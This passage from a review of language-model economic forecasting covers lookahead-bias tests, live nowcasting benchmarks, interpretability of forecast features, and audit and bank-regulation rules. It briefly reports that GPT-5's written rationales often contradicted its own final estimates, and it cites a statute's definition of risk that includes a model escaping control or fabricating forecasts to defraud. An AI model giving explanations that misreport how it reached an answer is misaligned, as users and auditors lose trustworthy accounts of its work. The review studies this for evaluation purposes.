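The first test assumes that a date far from the model's permitted knowledge has no effect of its own. This might be false, because a model could associate 2030 with science fiction, or give different answers for February and August because growth figures often have a seasonal pattern.

Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by setting the cutoff to August 2025, close to the models' release, and moving the pretended date forward as far as 2035. No model could know anything about those years, so the forecasts should have stayed the same. They tested 15 combinations for each model, pairing five sets of statistics with three variables. Leaving out the first three years, they looked for combinations in which at least a tenth of the dates gave a p-value of 0.001 or less. They found none for Kimi-K2, three for DeepSeek-V3.1 and seven for Qwen3.

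So the assumption is not strictly true. But in most of the affected combinations, changing one future date to another moved the forecasts much less than changing the real date to 2030. Some of Qwen3's growth forecasts followed the seasons, but when the researchers repeated the test with the same month in 2030 as in the real date, large differences remained. For the statistics of February 2025, Qwen3's sensitivity to the date was about as large as the effect the test was supposed to detect, so those results are weak evidence. Qwen3 also sometimes replied that it had too little data and gave 0.0 or "N/A", and the researchers kept these replies in the sample.

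A model could also misread the instructions and take the forecast date as the cutoff. It would then fail the first test without using anything from the future. The second test doesn't have this problem, because the two dates are the same.

Passing the test would not prove that a model avoids forbidden information either, because the model might use the same forbidden information with both dates and give the same forecasts. The results apply only to one strict prompt with three statistics, and to models that answer without long reasoning. An economist who uses a newer model or a longer prompt would have to run the test again, which takes 200 forecasts per date and variable.

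### Hiding names and dates

A model may still recall the outcome after the date and the names of companies and countries are removed from the prompt, so that "Kodak" becomes "Company A", because the remaining details can identify the case. For example, an economy with growth of 0.8 percent, inflation of 3.7 percent and an interest rate that has just fallen to 1 percent resembles the United States in late 2008 more than almost any other case. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models could reconstruct masked names and dates.

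Masking also removes information that a model could legitimately use to forecast. Roy and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which this loss could do more damage than the lookahead bias that masking was meant to remove. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), however, reports that Glasserman and Lin found that hiding company names improved a trading strategy based on headlines, even for dates inside the training period. The names had apparently distracted the model more than its memory had helped it. An economist who compares accuracy before and after masking therefore sees the net result of several effects and can't isolate the lookahead bias.

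Masking may work better for obscure numbers. In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, Izadyar (2026) gave GPT-4o about 175,000 undated economic data releases, such as a trade balance with its forecast and previous value, and asked whether each would strengthen the currency. When asked for the year of a release, the model was right only 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for a random guess among the 29 years.

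Izadyar also compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose training data end two years earlier. If memory had produced the results, GPT-3.5 should have fallen behind during those two years, but there was no significant change. Two years is a short period for such a comparison, but this result and the poor guesses about the year make memory a less likely explanation here than in the interest rate forecasts, where the prompt contained the date and very well-known statistics.

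### Measuring the chance of recall

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, leave the forecast as it is and measure how likely the model is to remember the outcome. They give it only a company's name, its stock market symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model may also answer "unknown". Instead of sampling an answer, they read the probabilities of the three words and calculate what they call Lookahead Propensity:

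LAP = P(up) + P(down)

Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up" for Kodak on 29 July 2020. The question did not mention that the company had announced a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, or that its shares had roughly quadrupled within a day. The average LAP across all companies in the sample was about 0.88 for 2020. For 2024, after the model's training cutoff in December 2023, none of the 7,806 questions gave a value above 0.0001.

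A high LAP shows that the model has an answer ready, but the model might not use it when it reads a headline. Gao and colleagues test for this with a regression:

return = b₁ × signal + b₂ × LAP + b₃ × (signal × LAP) + error

The signal is the model's rating of a headline, from −1 for bad news to 1 for good. If b₃ is positive, the signal predicts returns better on the days the model remembers. The test used about 91,000 headlines from 2012 to 2023. Next-day returns were 0.21 percentage points higher after good news than after neutral news, and each standard deviation increase in LAP widened that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third. A second test used the model to predict companies' investment from their calls with investors. There, the same increase in LAP strengthened the link between the model's predictions and actual investment by about 12 percent.

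A positive b₃ could also have a cause other than memory. The model has memorized days with a lot of press coverage, and headlines from those days may be more informative about the share price regardless of what the model has memorized. Gao and colleagues point out that the effect disappears for headlines from 2024, as it should if memory was the cause. But LAP was practically zero for every headline that year, so it varied too little for the regression to be likely to detect an effect. The fall in LAP is better evidence that it measures something from the training data.

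The method takes little compute and works with any model whose provider reveals token probabilities. It is harder to apply to whole economies because there is less data. Gao and colleagues had tens of thousands of company-date pairs, while US growth provides four observations a year.

Some researchers have tried to establish whether a model saw a particular text by measuring the probability it assigns to each word. These membership scores have performed poorly. Roy and colleagues compared seven models on the same dates, and the scores seemed to identify which models had a given date in their training data. After the researchers adjusted for some models producing higher scores overall, the results were close to chance. An earlier version of their paper claimed that filtering out "remembered" signals greatly improved a trading strategy, but they withdrew that claim after finding errors in their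 backtest. One error was that they had deducted trading costs from the rival strategies but not from their own.

### Models that stop at a fixed date

A chronologically consistent model is trained only on text written before a fixed date, so its forecasts of later events can't come from memory. ChronoGPT is a family of such models with a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024. An economist forecasting from March 2008 would use the version whose training text ends on 31 December 2007. DatedGPT is a similar family with yearly versions from 2013 to 2024.

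The main drawback of ChronoGPT and DatedGPT is their small size. They have about 1.55 billion and 1.3 billion parameters respectively, far fewer than the models economists would like to evaluate. A backtest with ChronoGPT does not directly measure the skill of Kimi-K2 or GPT-6 Astra. For early dates, there may also be too little text to train a model. The March 2008 forecast is also made without any news from January and February of that year, which a forecaster could legitimately have used.

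These models can at least indicate how much lookahead bias matters in a particular task. According to Roy and colleagues, ChronoGPT's developers compared their models with a much larger ordinary one on predicting next-day share returns from news. Both did about equally well after adjusting for risk, and the developers concluded that lookahead bias was modest in that setting. DatedGPT's developers, however, found that versions performed measurably better when their training text covered the period they were predicting.

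Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, propose to keep the large model and correct its token scores while it writes. They train one small model on what the large one should forget, such as news from after 2010, and another on what it should keep. The new score for each token is

new score = large model's score + α × (score from "keep" model − score from "forget" model)

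Suppose the large model gives "fall" a score of 2.5, the "forget" model gives it 3.0 and the "keep" model 1.0. If α is 1, the new score is 2.5 + (1.0 − 3.0) = 0.5, and the token becomes much less likely. In tests with Gemma 3 27B, this reduced the model's recall of company mergers with almost no loss of general ability. Using small models with 4 billion parameters adds about 30 percent to the computing power needed. If the small models use a different answer format, however, the correction can be noise. The method also needs access to the large model's scores, and someone still has to check that no relevant memory remains.

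Testing only on dates after the training cutoff avoids all of these problems. Live benchmarks, such as the one in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), go further by collecting forecasts before the outcome exists.

### Reading Federal Reserve statements

Arunkumar and colleagues used chronologically consistent models to test how much forecasts rely on memory. They analyzed 429 statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee from 2000 to 2026.

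The first test measured memory. Each model received only the name of a quarter and had to classify whether US growth in that quarter, as first published, was above or below 2 percent. The score is the AUC (also called the AUROC, as in the section on blind trials), which here measures how well a model's ratings separate strong quarters from weak ones.

A model with no memory of the outcomes can by luck score above 0.5, the AUC expected from random guessing. Suppose growth was strong in 8 of 10 early quarters and 4 of 10 later ones, and a model gives every early quarter the same score and every later quarter a lower one. It orders 48 of the 96 pairs of strong and weak quarters correctly, gets 8 wrong and ties on 40, for an AUC of (48 + 20) / 96 = 0.71, even though it has no information about any single quarter. The researchers therefore compared ordinary models with models that could not have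 learned the outcomes, using the same 100 quarters.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, using for each quarter a version that stops before the outcome | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, version that stops in 2011 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, version that stops in 2024 | 0.64 |
| Seven ordinary models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | 0.66 to 0.83 |

Arunkumar and colleagues take 0.64 as the level a model can reach without memory. The 2011 version is an imperfect example because its training text could have covered 47 of the 100 quarters. It still scored about 0.6 on the other 53, so the warning against using 0.5 as the benchmark still applies.

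Six of the seven ordinary models did better than the memory-free ChronoGPT in the first row, even after correcting for seven comparisons. They appear to have learned which years had strong growth. The test could not show whether they remembered individual quarters, since most years contained too few quarters of one kind or the other. None of the seven clearly beat the 2024 version of ChronoGPT after the same correction. That version had also been trained on text from the whole period, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from memory and how much from the models' size and quality.

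The researchers then measured what this memory was worth. Each model read the latest Federal Reserve document and rated it on five points, such as the risk of inflation. A statistical model combined the ratings with ordinary economic data to estimate growth in the current quarter, an exercise called nowcasting. If memory helps, ordinary models should produce smaller errors than the memory-free one. With ratings from the memory-free ChronoGPT, the typical error was 1.962 percentage points, and with those from Qwen2.5-14B it was 1.895. The gain is

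(1.962 − 1.895) / 1.962 = 3.4 percent

This was the joint largest gain among eight models that could have seen the outcomes. The smallest was −0.9 percent, meaning errors grew. For all eight, the margin of uncertainty included zero. A gain would have had to be 8.8 to 13.1 percent, depending on the model, for the comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

The gains depended heavily on single years. Without 2021, all eight became negative, and without 2020 they ranged from zero to 7.7 percent. The 2011 version of ChronoGPT, whose training data can't have included any of the outcomes in the test, also did worse without 2021. That suggests the memory-free reader performed poorly in 2021, not that the others had memorized it. The statistical model was also poorly suited to detecting improvements, because it predicted growth no better than the average of past growth rates.

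### Why the findings are compatible

The fake date tests found strong signs that models use forbidden information, while the Federal Reserve study found no measurable benefit from memory. Both can be true, partly because a fake date test detects any change in the forecasts, whether or not it makes them more accurate. Information about the 2008 oil price changed Qwen3's reasoning, for example, but the resulting forecast was bad. In Ludwig and colleagues' terms, a model can be trained on the outcomes without forecasting them much better.

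Memory also had less opportunity to affect the result in the Federal Reserve study. Kimi-K2 generated the interest rate forecast itself, from a prompt that stated the date, whereas the models in the Federal Reserve study were much smaller and only rated a document on five points. A model that has memorized the strong growth of 2021 might rate a statement from that year as slightly more optimistic, but the statistical model then determines how much weight the rating gets.

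The most important difference is the amount of data. Eliseev and Seleznev could draw 100 forecasts for each date, and could have drawn 1,000 if they had needed them. Nobody can draw more outcomes. The nowcasts covered 50 quarters, however many times the models read each document. The smallest detectable gain shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of quarters, so detecting a gain of 3.4 percent instead of 8.8 would take at least

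50 × (8.8 / 3.4)² ≈ 335 quarters

or about 84 years of data. An economist who suspects that memory has improved her backtest by a few percent therefore can't settle the matter by looking at its accuracy. Asking the model about the outcomes directly, or changing the date in the prompt, will tell her more.

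## Live forecasts and attempts to look inside the forecasting model

An economist who records a model's forecast before the official release rules out lookahead bias, because nobody has published the outcome yet. She can even let the model search the web, because everything it finds is also available to other forecasters.

Testing a model on live forecasts can take years. Suppose a model comes closer to the published figure than professional forecasters do in 55 percent of releases. An evaluator would need about 780 releases to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this from a coin flip at the usual 5 percent significance level. That would take 65 years with one monthly indicator, or a little over four years with sixteen if their errors were independent. By then, the provider may well have retired the model.

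### How LiveMacroEval works

In August 2026, *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* introduced LiveMacroEval, a live test of nowcasts for sixteen US indicators of production, spending and prices, employment, and housing. Four models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-80B) estimated each indicator every hour, from the last week of the month it covered until its official release. The main test covered releases from 1 December 2025 to 5 May 2026.

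A live forecasting test has to run before the figure is published. When the researchers kept GPT-5 running after three releases, its estimates moved to the published figure within a day, so a test run one day late would have measured its ability to look up the number.

The researchers compared the models with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional forecasters. Errors in thousands of jobs and errors in percentage points can't simply be added up, so they converted each estimate into a predicted movement of US share prices:

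predicted return = β × (model's estimate − consensus) / σ

Here σ is the typical size of a surprise in that indicator, and β is how much share prices have historically moved after a surprise of that size. For consumer prices, β is −0.11 percent. If σ is 0.1 percentage points and a model estimates 3.3 percent when the consensus is 3.1, the predicted return is −0.22 percent. The researchers compared this with the actual return from 5 minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it:

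score = (C − M) / (C + M)

M is the sum of the model's squared errors in predicting returns. C is the same sum for the consensus, which by definition predicts no surprise and therefore no movement. A score above zero means the model beat the consensus.

This method gives 61 percent of the total weight to consumer prices and a survey of manufacturers combined, and 0.06 percent to sales of existing homes. Under this method, a model can estimate an indicator correctly and still lose points because share prices moved for another reason.

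### A tie with the professionals

In a shorter test in summer 2026, the researchers also tried Claude as a team of agents, with one gathering estimates and another checking them.

| Forecaster | December 2025 to May 2026 | 9 July to 7 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single prompt | −0.029 | −0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, team of agents | – | +0.020 |
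| Statistical model using past values only | −0.118 | −0.611 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | – |

GPT-5's score of +0.004 in the main test means that its squared errors were 0.8 percent smaller than those of the consensus, which the researchers rightly call a tie. However, their confidence intervals reflect only the uncertainty about β, with the releases held fixed, so they leave out the luck of which months were in the test. GPT-5's drop in the summer suggests that this luck matters, although one month contains too few releases to show that the model got worse.

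The team of agents did better partly because it stayed close to the consensus. Its estimates differed from the consensus by an average of 0.26σ, compared with 0.97σ for the single prompt, while the actual surprises averaged 0.62σ. Repeating the consensus would have scored zero, better than every model in the main test except GPT-5. The team's lead over the single prompt was not statistically significant on this score.

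The researchers found that the models' final estimates were typically 0.42σ from the consensus and did not move towards it as the release approached, which makes simple copying unlikely. They also argue that the models couldn't have copied the consensus because Bloomberg distributes it only to paying customers. This argument is weaker, because for the summer test the researchers themselves took the consensus from Investing.com, a public site that GPT-5 sometimes cited as a source. The models' estimates were still not independent of the professionals', because the prompt told the models to look up expert consensus.

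The researchers also simulated a one-dollar bet every hour on Polymarket, a prediction market. During one period GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on economic growth, but they all depended on a single published figure, so they count as one result. The bets do show how an estimate changed over time. GPT-5's last estimate of inflation for March 2026 was correct at 3.3 percent, but it lost $86.50 across 128 bets on that figure because many of its earlier estimates were too low.

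### Errors by indicator

Three indicators accounted for 87 percent of the models' average shortfall against the consensus: consumer prices, retail sales and the price index that the Federal Reserve uses for its inflation target. The models had little room to improve on the professionals' inflation forecasts, because the consensus for consumer prices was within 0.1 percentage points of the published rate in four of five months. On average, the models beat the consensus on four indicators: the manufacturing survey, industrial production, building permits and sales of existing homes.

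All four models did badly when an indicator suddenly changed direction. The table shows the three clearest cases, as percentage changes from the previous month.

| Source of figure | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official release | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Bloomberg consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
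| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

The models' forecasts for retail sales were nearly the same, and all were more than a percentage point too low, so their agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

GPT-5 also wrote a short rationale for each estimate. The researchers checked the arithmetic in 604 rationales from summer 2026 and found that the final estimate differed from the model's own calculation in 69.5 percent of them. In one, GPT-5 started from first-quarter output of $24,066 billion, added growth of 1.3 percent to get $24,379 billion, and then lowered that to $24,050 billion with the words "shave modestly". The multiplication is correct, but 1.3 percent was an annual rate, so one quarter's growth would give only about $24,144 billion. The adjustment also turned growth into a slight decline. Readers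 can find these faults in the rationale but can't tell from it what led the model to $24,050 billion.

On 8 April 2026, GPT-5's estimates of March inflation jumped from about 2.7 to about 3 percent. The researchers link the jump to a report of falling petrol stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting, both published that day. That is plausible, but they did not record what the model searched for or read. Running the model again without one of the documents would have tested the link.

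### Forecasts of job postings

In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) tested language models' forecasts of labour demand. They used an index of job postings in 55 sectors from the recruitment site Indeed, and World Economic Forum figures on AI-related occupations in ten sectors. They gave the models past values and asked them to predict later ones directly (the direct prompt), as growth factors such as 1.05 (the multiplier prompt), or after listing relevant events (the event prompt). The table gives the mean squared errors for GPT-4o-mini.

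| Method | Indeed, yearly, 2024–25 | Indeed, quarterly, 2024–25 | Forum, 2023–24 | Forum, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 821 | 1,206 | 1,881 | 838 |
| Multiplier | 656 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 2,124 | 1,131 |
| Event | 736 | 1,351 | 1,994 | 889 |
| Average of the last three values | 1,525 | 526 | 2,572 | 1,537 |

The error is enormous because multipliers compound. If a model writes a quarterly multiplier of 105 instead of 1.05, the forecast after eight quarters is about 10¹⁶ times the starting value.

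GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than the simple average on the yearly postings, but that average used three whole years and so was slow to reflect recent changes. On the quarterly postings, the simple average had a typical error of about 23 index points, compared with 35 for the best GPT-4o-mini prompt. The data end on 10 October 2025, so the last quarter includes only ten days of postings.

Osborn and colleagues also told the models to answer in one of seven roles. On the quarterly postings, the mean squared error was 1,335 for a general economic analyst, 1,579 for a human resources manager and 2,797 for an AI researcher. The choice of role could therefore double the error, but no role came close to the simple average. On yearly postings, the human resources manager did best instead. A role chosen because it did best on past data will probably do less well on new data.

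The results on the Forum's figures are harder to interpret. The figures draw heavily on a survey of more than 1,000 employers, so a low error partly means that the model's forecasts matched employers' estimates. Most of the years from 2020 to 2024 also came before the models' training cutoffs in October and December 2023. Osborn and colleagues suspect that this explains why errors were lower for this period than for 2023 to 2024. Memorized training data may have reduced the errors, but the simple average was also more accurate over the longer period, so those years were probably easier to forecast as well.

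GPT-4o-mini and the two Llama 3.1 models in the study are now old. LiveMacroEval provides newer forecasts of total employment and the unemployment rate. All of its four models scored close to zero on the two indicators combined, though Qwen3-235B kept its unemployment estimate at 3.9 percent for two months while the actual rate was 4.3 to 4.4 percent. These forecasts cover the whole economy, so they do not show whether models can predict which occupations will lose jobs to AI.

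### Simulated forecasters

An economist can simulate a panel of professional forecasters by prompting a model to answer as different survey members, such as a bank economist in Frankfurt. According to *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Iadisernia and Camassa did this with GPT-4o in 2025 and matched the forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey.

Such agreement shows that a model can reproduce what professionals typically expect, which could help to test new survey questions cheaply. Like Bybee's results, it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. Many past survey results are also public, so the model may have memorized them even if it hasn't memorized the outcomes being forecast.

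Nor does a large simulated panel provide many independent opinions. If the errors of n forecasters all have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Thirty simulated economists who share one model and have a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones. If their forecasts are close together, that says little about how uncertain the outcome is.

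Giving the model a role may also change more than the economist intended. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B to choose between two projects with the same risk but different expected value, so the more valuable project was the better choice for any investor, however cautious. When the researchers prompted the model to be more and more risk-averse, it eventually chose the worse project. When they instead strengthened a feature for risk aversion in its activations, it chose the better one at every strength they tried. The prompts had also changed unrelated features and weakened those concerned with evaluating investments. So a simulated forecaster told to be cautious may predict lower growth than one told to be bold for reasons other than caution.

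### Economic concepts inside the model

Chen and colleagues also tried to find out which concepts a forecast draws on. They matched 7,278 of the 131,072 features in a published sparse autoencoder to 46 economic topics, such as monetary policy. They then had the model read news articles and forecast fourteen economic variables, and they used gradients to estimate how much each topic contributed. Forecasts of interest rates on top-rated bonds drew most on topics related to financial markets, and forecasts of business investment drew most on topics related to companies' spending.

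These contributions differed sharply from the reasons the model gave for its forecasts. The mismatch is evidence against the model's explanations, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because gradients can also be a poor measure of what matters, as described earlier. The selection also leaves out more than 94 percent of the features. A feature for monetary policy could be active both when the model reasons about interest rates and when it recalls the published rate, so the method can't easily distinguish forecasting from recall.

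For thirteen of the fourteen variables, the model's forecasts correlated with human surveys about as well as in Bybee's earlier study. The exception was the interest rate on three-month US government debt. During the 2008 financial crisis, the model predicted that this rate would rise, while professional forecasters predicted a fall. Its explanation mentioned investors looking for safe assets but not the central bank's rate cuts. When the researchers strengthened a feature for quantitative easing (large-scale bond purchases by a central bank), the model predicted a fall and cited the central bank's response.

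This shows that the feature can change the forecast, but not that its weakness caused the original error. The researchers knew the right answer, and a feature that pushes every interest rate forecast down would also have corrected this one. Their explanation would be more convincing if the feature were weak in the articles that led to errors and strong in those that didn't, and if strengthening it left correct forecasts of rising rates unchanged. An economist could also add a sentence about the rate cuts to the prompt and see whether that corrects the forecast.

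In another experiment, Chen and colleagues weakened a feature for positive sentiment while the model rated company news. The model rated fewer items as good news, and the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of a portfolio based on the ratings rose from 4.24 to 4.51. This correction is useful, but it shifts all the ratings and doesn't explain why the model gave any particular one.

Using features as inputs to a separate forecasting model comes closer to an explanation. A portfolio based on the 7,278 labelled features had a Sharpe ratio of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for one based on the language model's ordinary activations. If the separate model is a simple weighted sum, an auditor can see exactly how much each feature contributed, although the labels may still be wrong. *SAE-FiRE* uses selected features in a similar way to predict whether companies' earnings will surprise investors.

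In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat and Shater of the bank Barclays applied white-box methods to tasks such as trading, assessing credit risk and judging the sentiment of financial news. They used sparse autoencoders on Gemma. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would predict from that layer. They also used patching, which swaps activations between runs, as described earlier. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already discussed applications to financial services, though Tatsat and Shater believed theirs was the first such work in finance.

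Tatsat and Shater hope that these methods will help banks meet regulators' demands for transparency. They separate methods that observe a model from those that change it. A bank that wants to explain a credit rating needs evidence from both kinds of method, for the reasons given in the section on interventions.

*Sparse Reasoning Chains* adds a step in which a language model turns the active features into a written explanation of a company's risk. The paper reports that these explanations are more faithful than those the model gives by itself. But the language model may add plausible details of its own, so an auditor would have to test the written explanation as well as the features.

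### When a good record is enough

A company that buys fuel every month can reasonably use a forecast that nobody can explain if it has been accurate for long enough, because the company's many small gains and losses will average out. But a record of accuracy doesn't show under what conditions the forecast will fail. Suppose a model forecasts inflation well except in months with an oil shock, which occur one month in 24 on average. The chance that a 20-month record contains no shock, and so gives the company no warning of this failure, is (23/24)²⁰, or about 43 percent.

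Something similar may have happened to Qwen3-80B. It won 70 percent of its simulated bets on inflation for February 2026. For March, when energy prices pushed inflation up to 3.3 percent, it lost all 128. Its final estimate was 2.7 percent, and its estimates varied less in the week before the release than any other model's. The researchers think it was following core inflation, which excludes food and energy and stood at 2.6 percent. A user could have tested for this in February by giving the model an invented report of an oil shock and checking whether its estimate rose. If it didn't, she would have known not to rely on the model after a jump in oil prices.

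## What laws and institutions require of auditors and forecasters

A company can decide whether to test a forecasting model on an invented oil shock before relying on it. A bank may have to convince its own validators or a supervisor that it understands the model, and an outside auditor can run only the tests that its access allows. Several rules on these matters changed in 2026, but few apply to economic forecasts.

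### What each level of access can answer

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026), a review of auditing practice, treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit. It also describes white-box access and "outside-the-box" access to records such as the training data. The table uses a finer division of access for the three questions about an output.

| What the auditor can see | Is the answer right? | What produced it? | Would it recur? |
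|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Yes, once the outcome is known | Shows which changes to the prompt alter the answer | Yes, while the provider keeps the same model |
| Hidden reasoning | Reveals some errors in data or arithmetic | Suggests causes, but may omit the decisive one | Shows whether runs reach the answer in the same way |
| Activations | Rarely helps | Shows which features affect the answer, if the auditor can change them | Adds little |
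| Weights | Rarely helps | Allow every test on activations, and further training | Yes, even after the provider retires the model |
| Training records | Show whether a backtest included outcomes the model had read | Can reveal faulty examples | Add little |

Deeper access helps with only some questions. An economist can measure the accuracy of a model's inflation forecasts from its outputs alone, given enough time. To trust a backtest, she needs the training records. The weights are a poor substitute because membership scores have performed badly. Diakopoulos likewise advises matching access to the purpose of the audit. For example, an auditor needs the weights to check whether further training would undo a model's safety training.

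Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that a product built on a model with published weights may add instructions, filters and retrieved documents that its users cannot see. For a forecast made with web search, a log of what the model read may therefore be more useful than the weights. Such a log would have helped explain why GPT-5 raised its estimate of March inflation on 8 April 2026.

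A developer's own staff have the most access to its models, but also the most to lose from a bad result. Diakopoulos suggests calling a product team's check of its own work an evaluation rather than an audit. Outsiders who want to examine a model before its release need the developer's invitation or a legal right of access.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the right to inspect models mainly to regulators. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell businesses that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for large-scale risks. The EU's AI Office can request access to a model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

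These duties are the same whether people use the model to forecast inflation or to write poems. They don't entitle an economist outside the AI Office to see the model's activations or weights. The public summary is unlikely to help with a backtest either, since it can list a news site as a source without showing whether the training data included a particular month's inflation figure.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, and bases it on the output of a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, even if it has only black-box access to a model that another company developed.

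This right covers decisions about people, so nobody can use it to demand an explanation of a published inflation forecast. But forecasts can be used in decisions that the right does cover. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and a bank's system might use a forecast of regional unemployment. It also includes systems that assign people to vocational training, so the right could apply if an employment office used a job-exposure score to allocate places. Those scores vary greatly depending on which model produced them.

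The rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. An amendment of July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before then.

### Illinois and California

In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). It was the only AI law in the United States at the time that required third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety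 framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, not whether the model's answers are right. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and state authorities also get a redacted copy.

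The Act's definition of catastrophic risk would normally exclude even a disastrous forecast. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If a pension fund lost $2 billion by trusting a mistaken interest rate forecast, the loss would exceed the threshold, but the model would have done none of these things. An AI agent that invented forecasts to defraud investors might qualify, since the listed crimes include theft by false pretense.

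From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not review their own work or assign to an audit anyone who held a responsible position in the audited area within the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This rule would help readers of any audit, because an auditor who saw only outputs couldn't present the result as an examination of the whole system.

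A covered audit assesses controls a company needs to comply with state law. An economist who tests whether a model has memorised the 2006 interest rate is not conducting a covered audit and doesn't have to register. Registration doesn't give an auditor access to a model. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, sets out how third-party organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law.

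More such rules may follow. DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft that would require large developers to hire government-licensed verification organisations, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar scheme.

### Model risk at US banks

The rules closest to forecasting concern model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. US regulators first set out their joint approach in 2011, in a document known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced it in April 2026.

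The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A regression that forecasts inflation fits this definition, but a chatbot's inflation forecast is out of scope because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Mixed systems are harder to classify. In the study of Federal Reserve statements described earlier, a statistical model used a language model's ratings as inputs. The guidance covers the statistical model, whose inputs validators should examine for quality, but it does not explain how to examine inputs that a language model produced.

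Under the footnote that contains the exclusion, banks should still use their own risk management to decide which controls chatbots need. But the guidance is not binding even for ordinary models, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The 2026 change also removed older advice on explainability. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, withdrew a 2021 handbook. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), that handbook had extended the 2011 guidance to AI and included the question of whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC announced that the regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. An opinion piece in American Banker complains that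 bankers meanwhile have to work out many of the answers themselves.

A bank could still apply the guidance to a language model voluntarily. The table shows how the guidance's three parts of validation might work for an inflation forecaster.

| Part of validation | What the guidance describes | Possible test of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examine design, data and assumptions, or use interpretability measures and comparisons with other models | Change the date or one economic fact in the prompt, and compare the forecasts with a simple statistical model's |
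| Outcomes analysis | Compare outputs with real outcomes | Score forecasts recorded before the official release |
| Ongoing monitoring | Check whether performance changes with conditions | Repeat a fixed set of prompts, especially after the provider updates the model |

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. For example, a bank's economist who finds that a forecast depends on the date in the prompt needs the authority to stop the bank from using that forecast.

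### Supervisors in other countries

In *Managing explanations*, which the Bank for International Settlements published in September 2025 as its researchers' own view, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compare guidance from five countries. Most of the guidance doesn't mention explainability by name, but it requires banks to document a model's logic and have independent staff assess it. The researchers think complex models may not comply with such rules under a strict reading. They also note that a model nobody can explain tends to get a high risk rating, which brings stricter requirements, including those that depend on explaining it.

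The countries differ most on models bought from another company. Japan's guidance accepts that a bank may have to validate such a model with the best information available. The 2011 US guidance allowed banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which tests how outputs respond to changed inputs, and on comparisons with other models. By contrast, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it. Read literally, this requirement would exclude every leading commercial language model, because no customer knows how the developer trained it.

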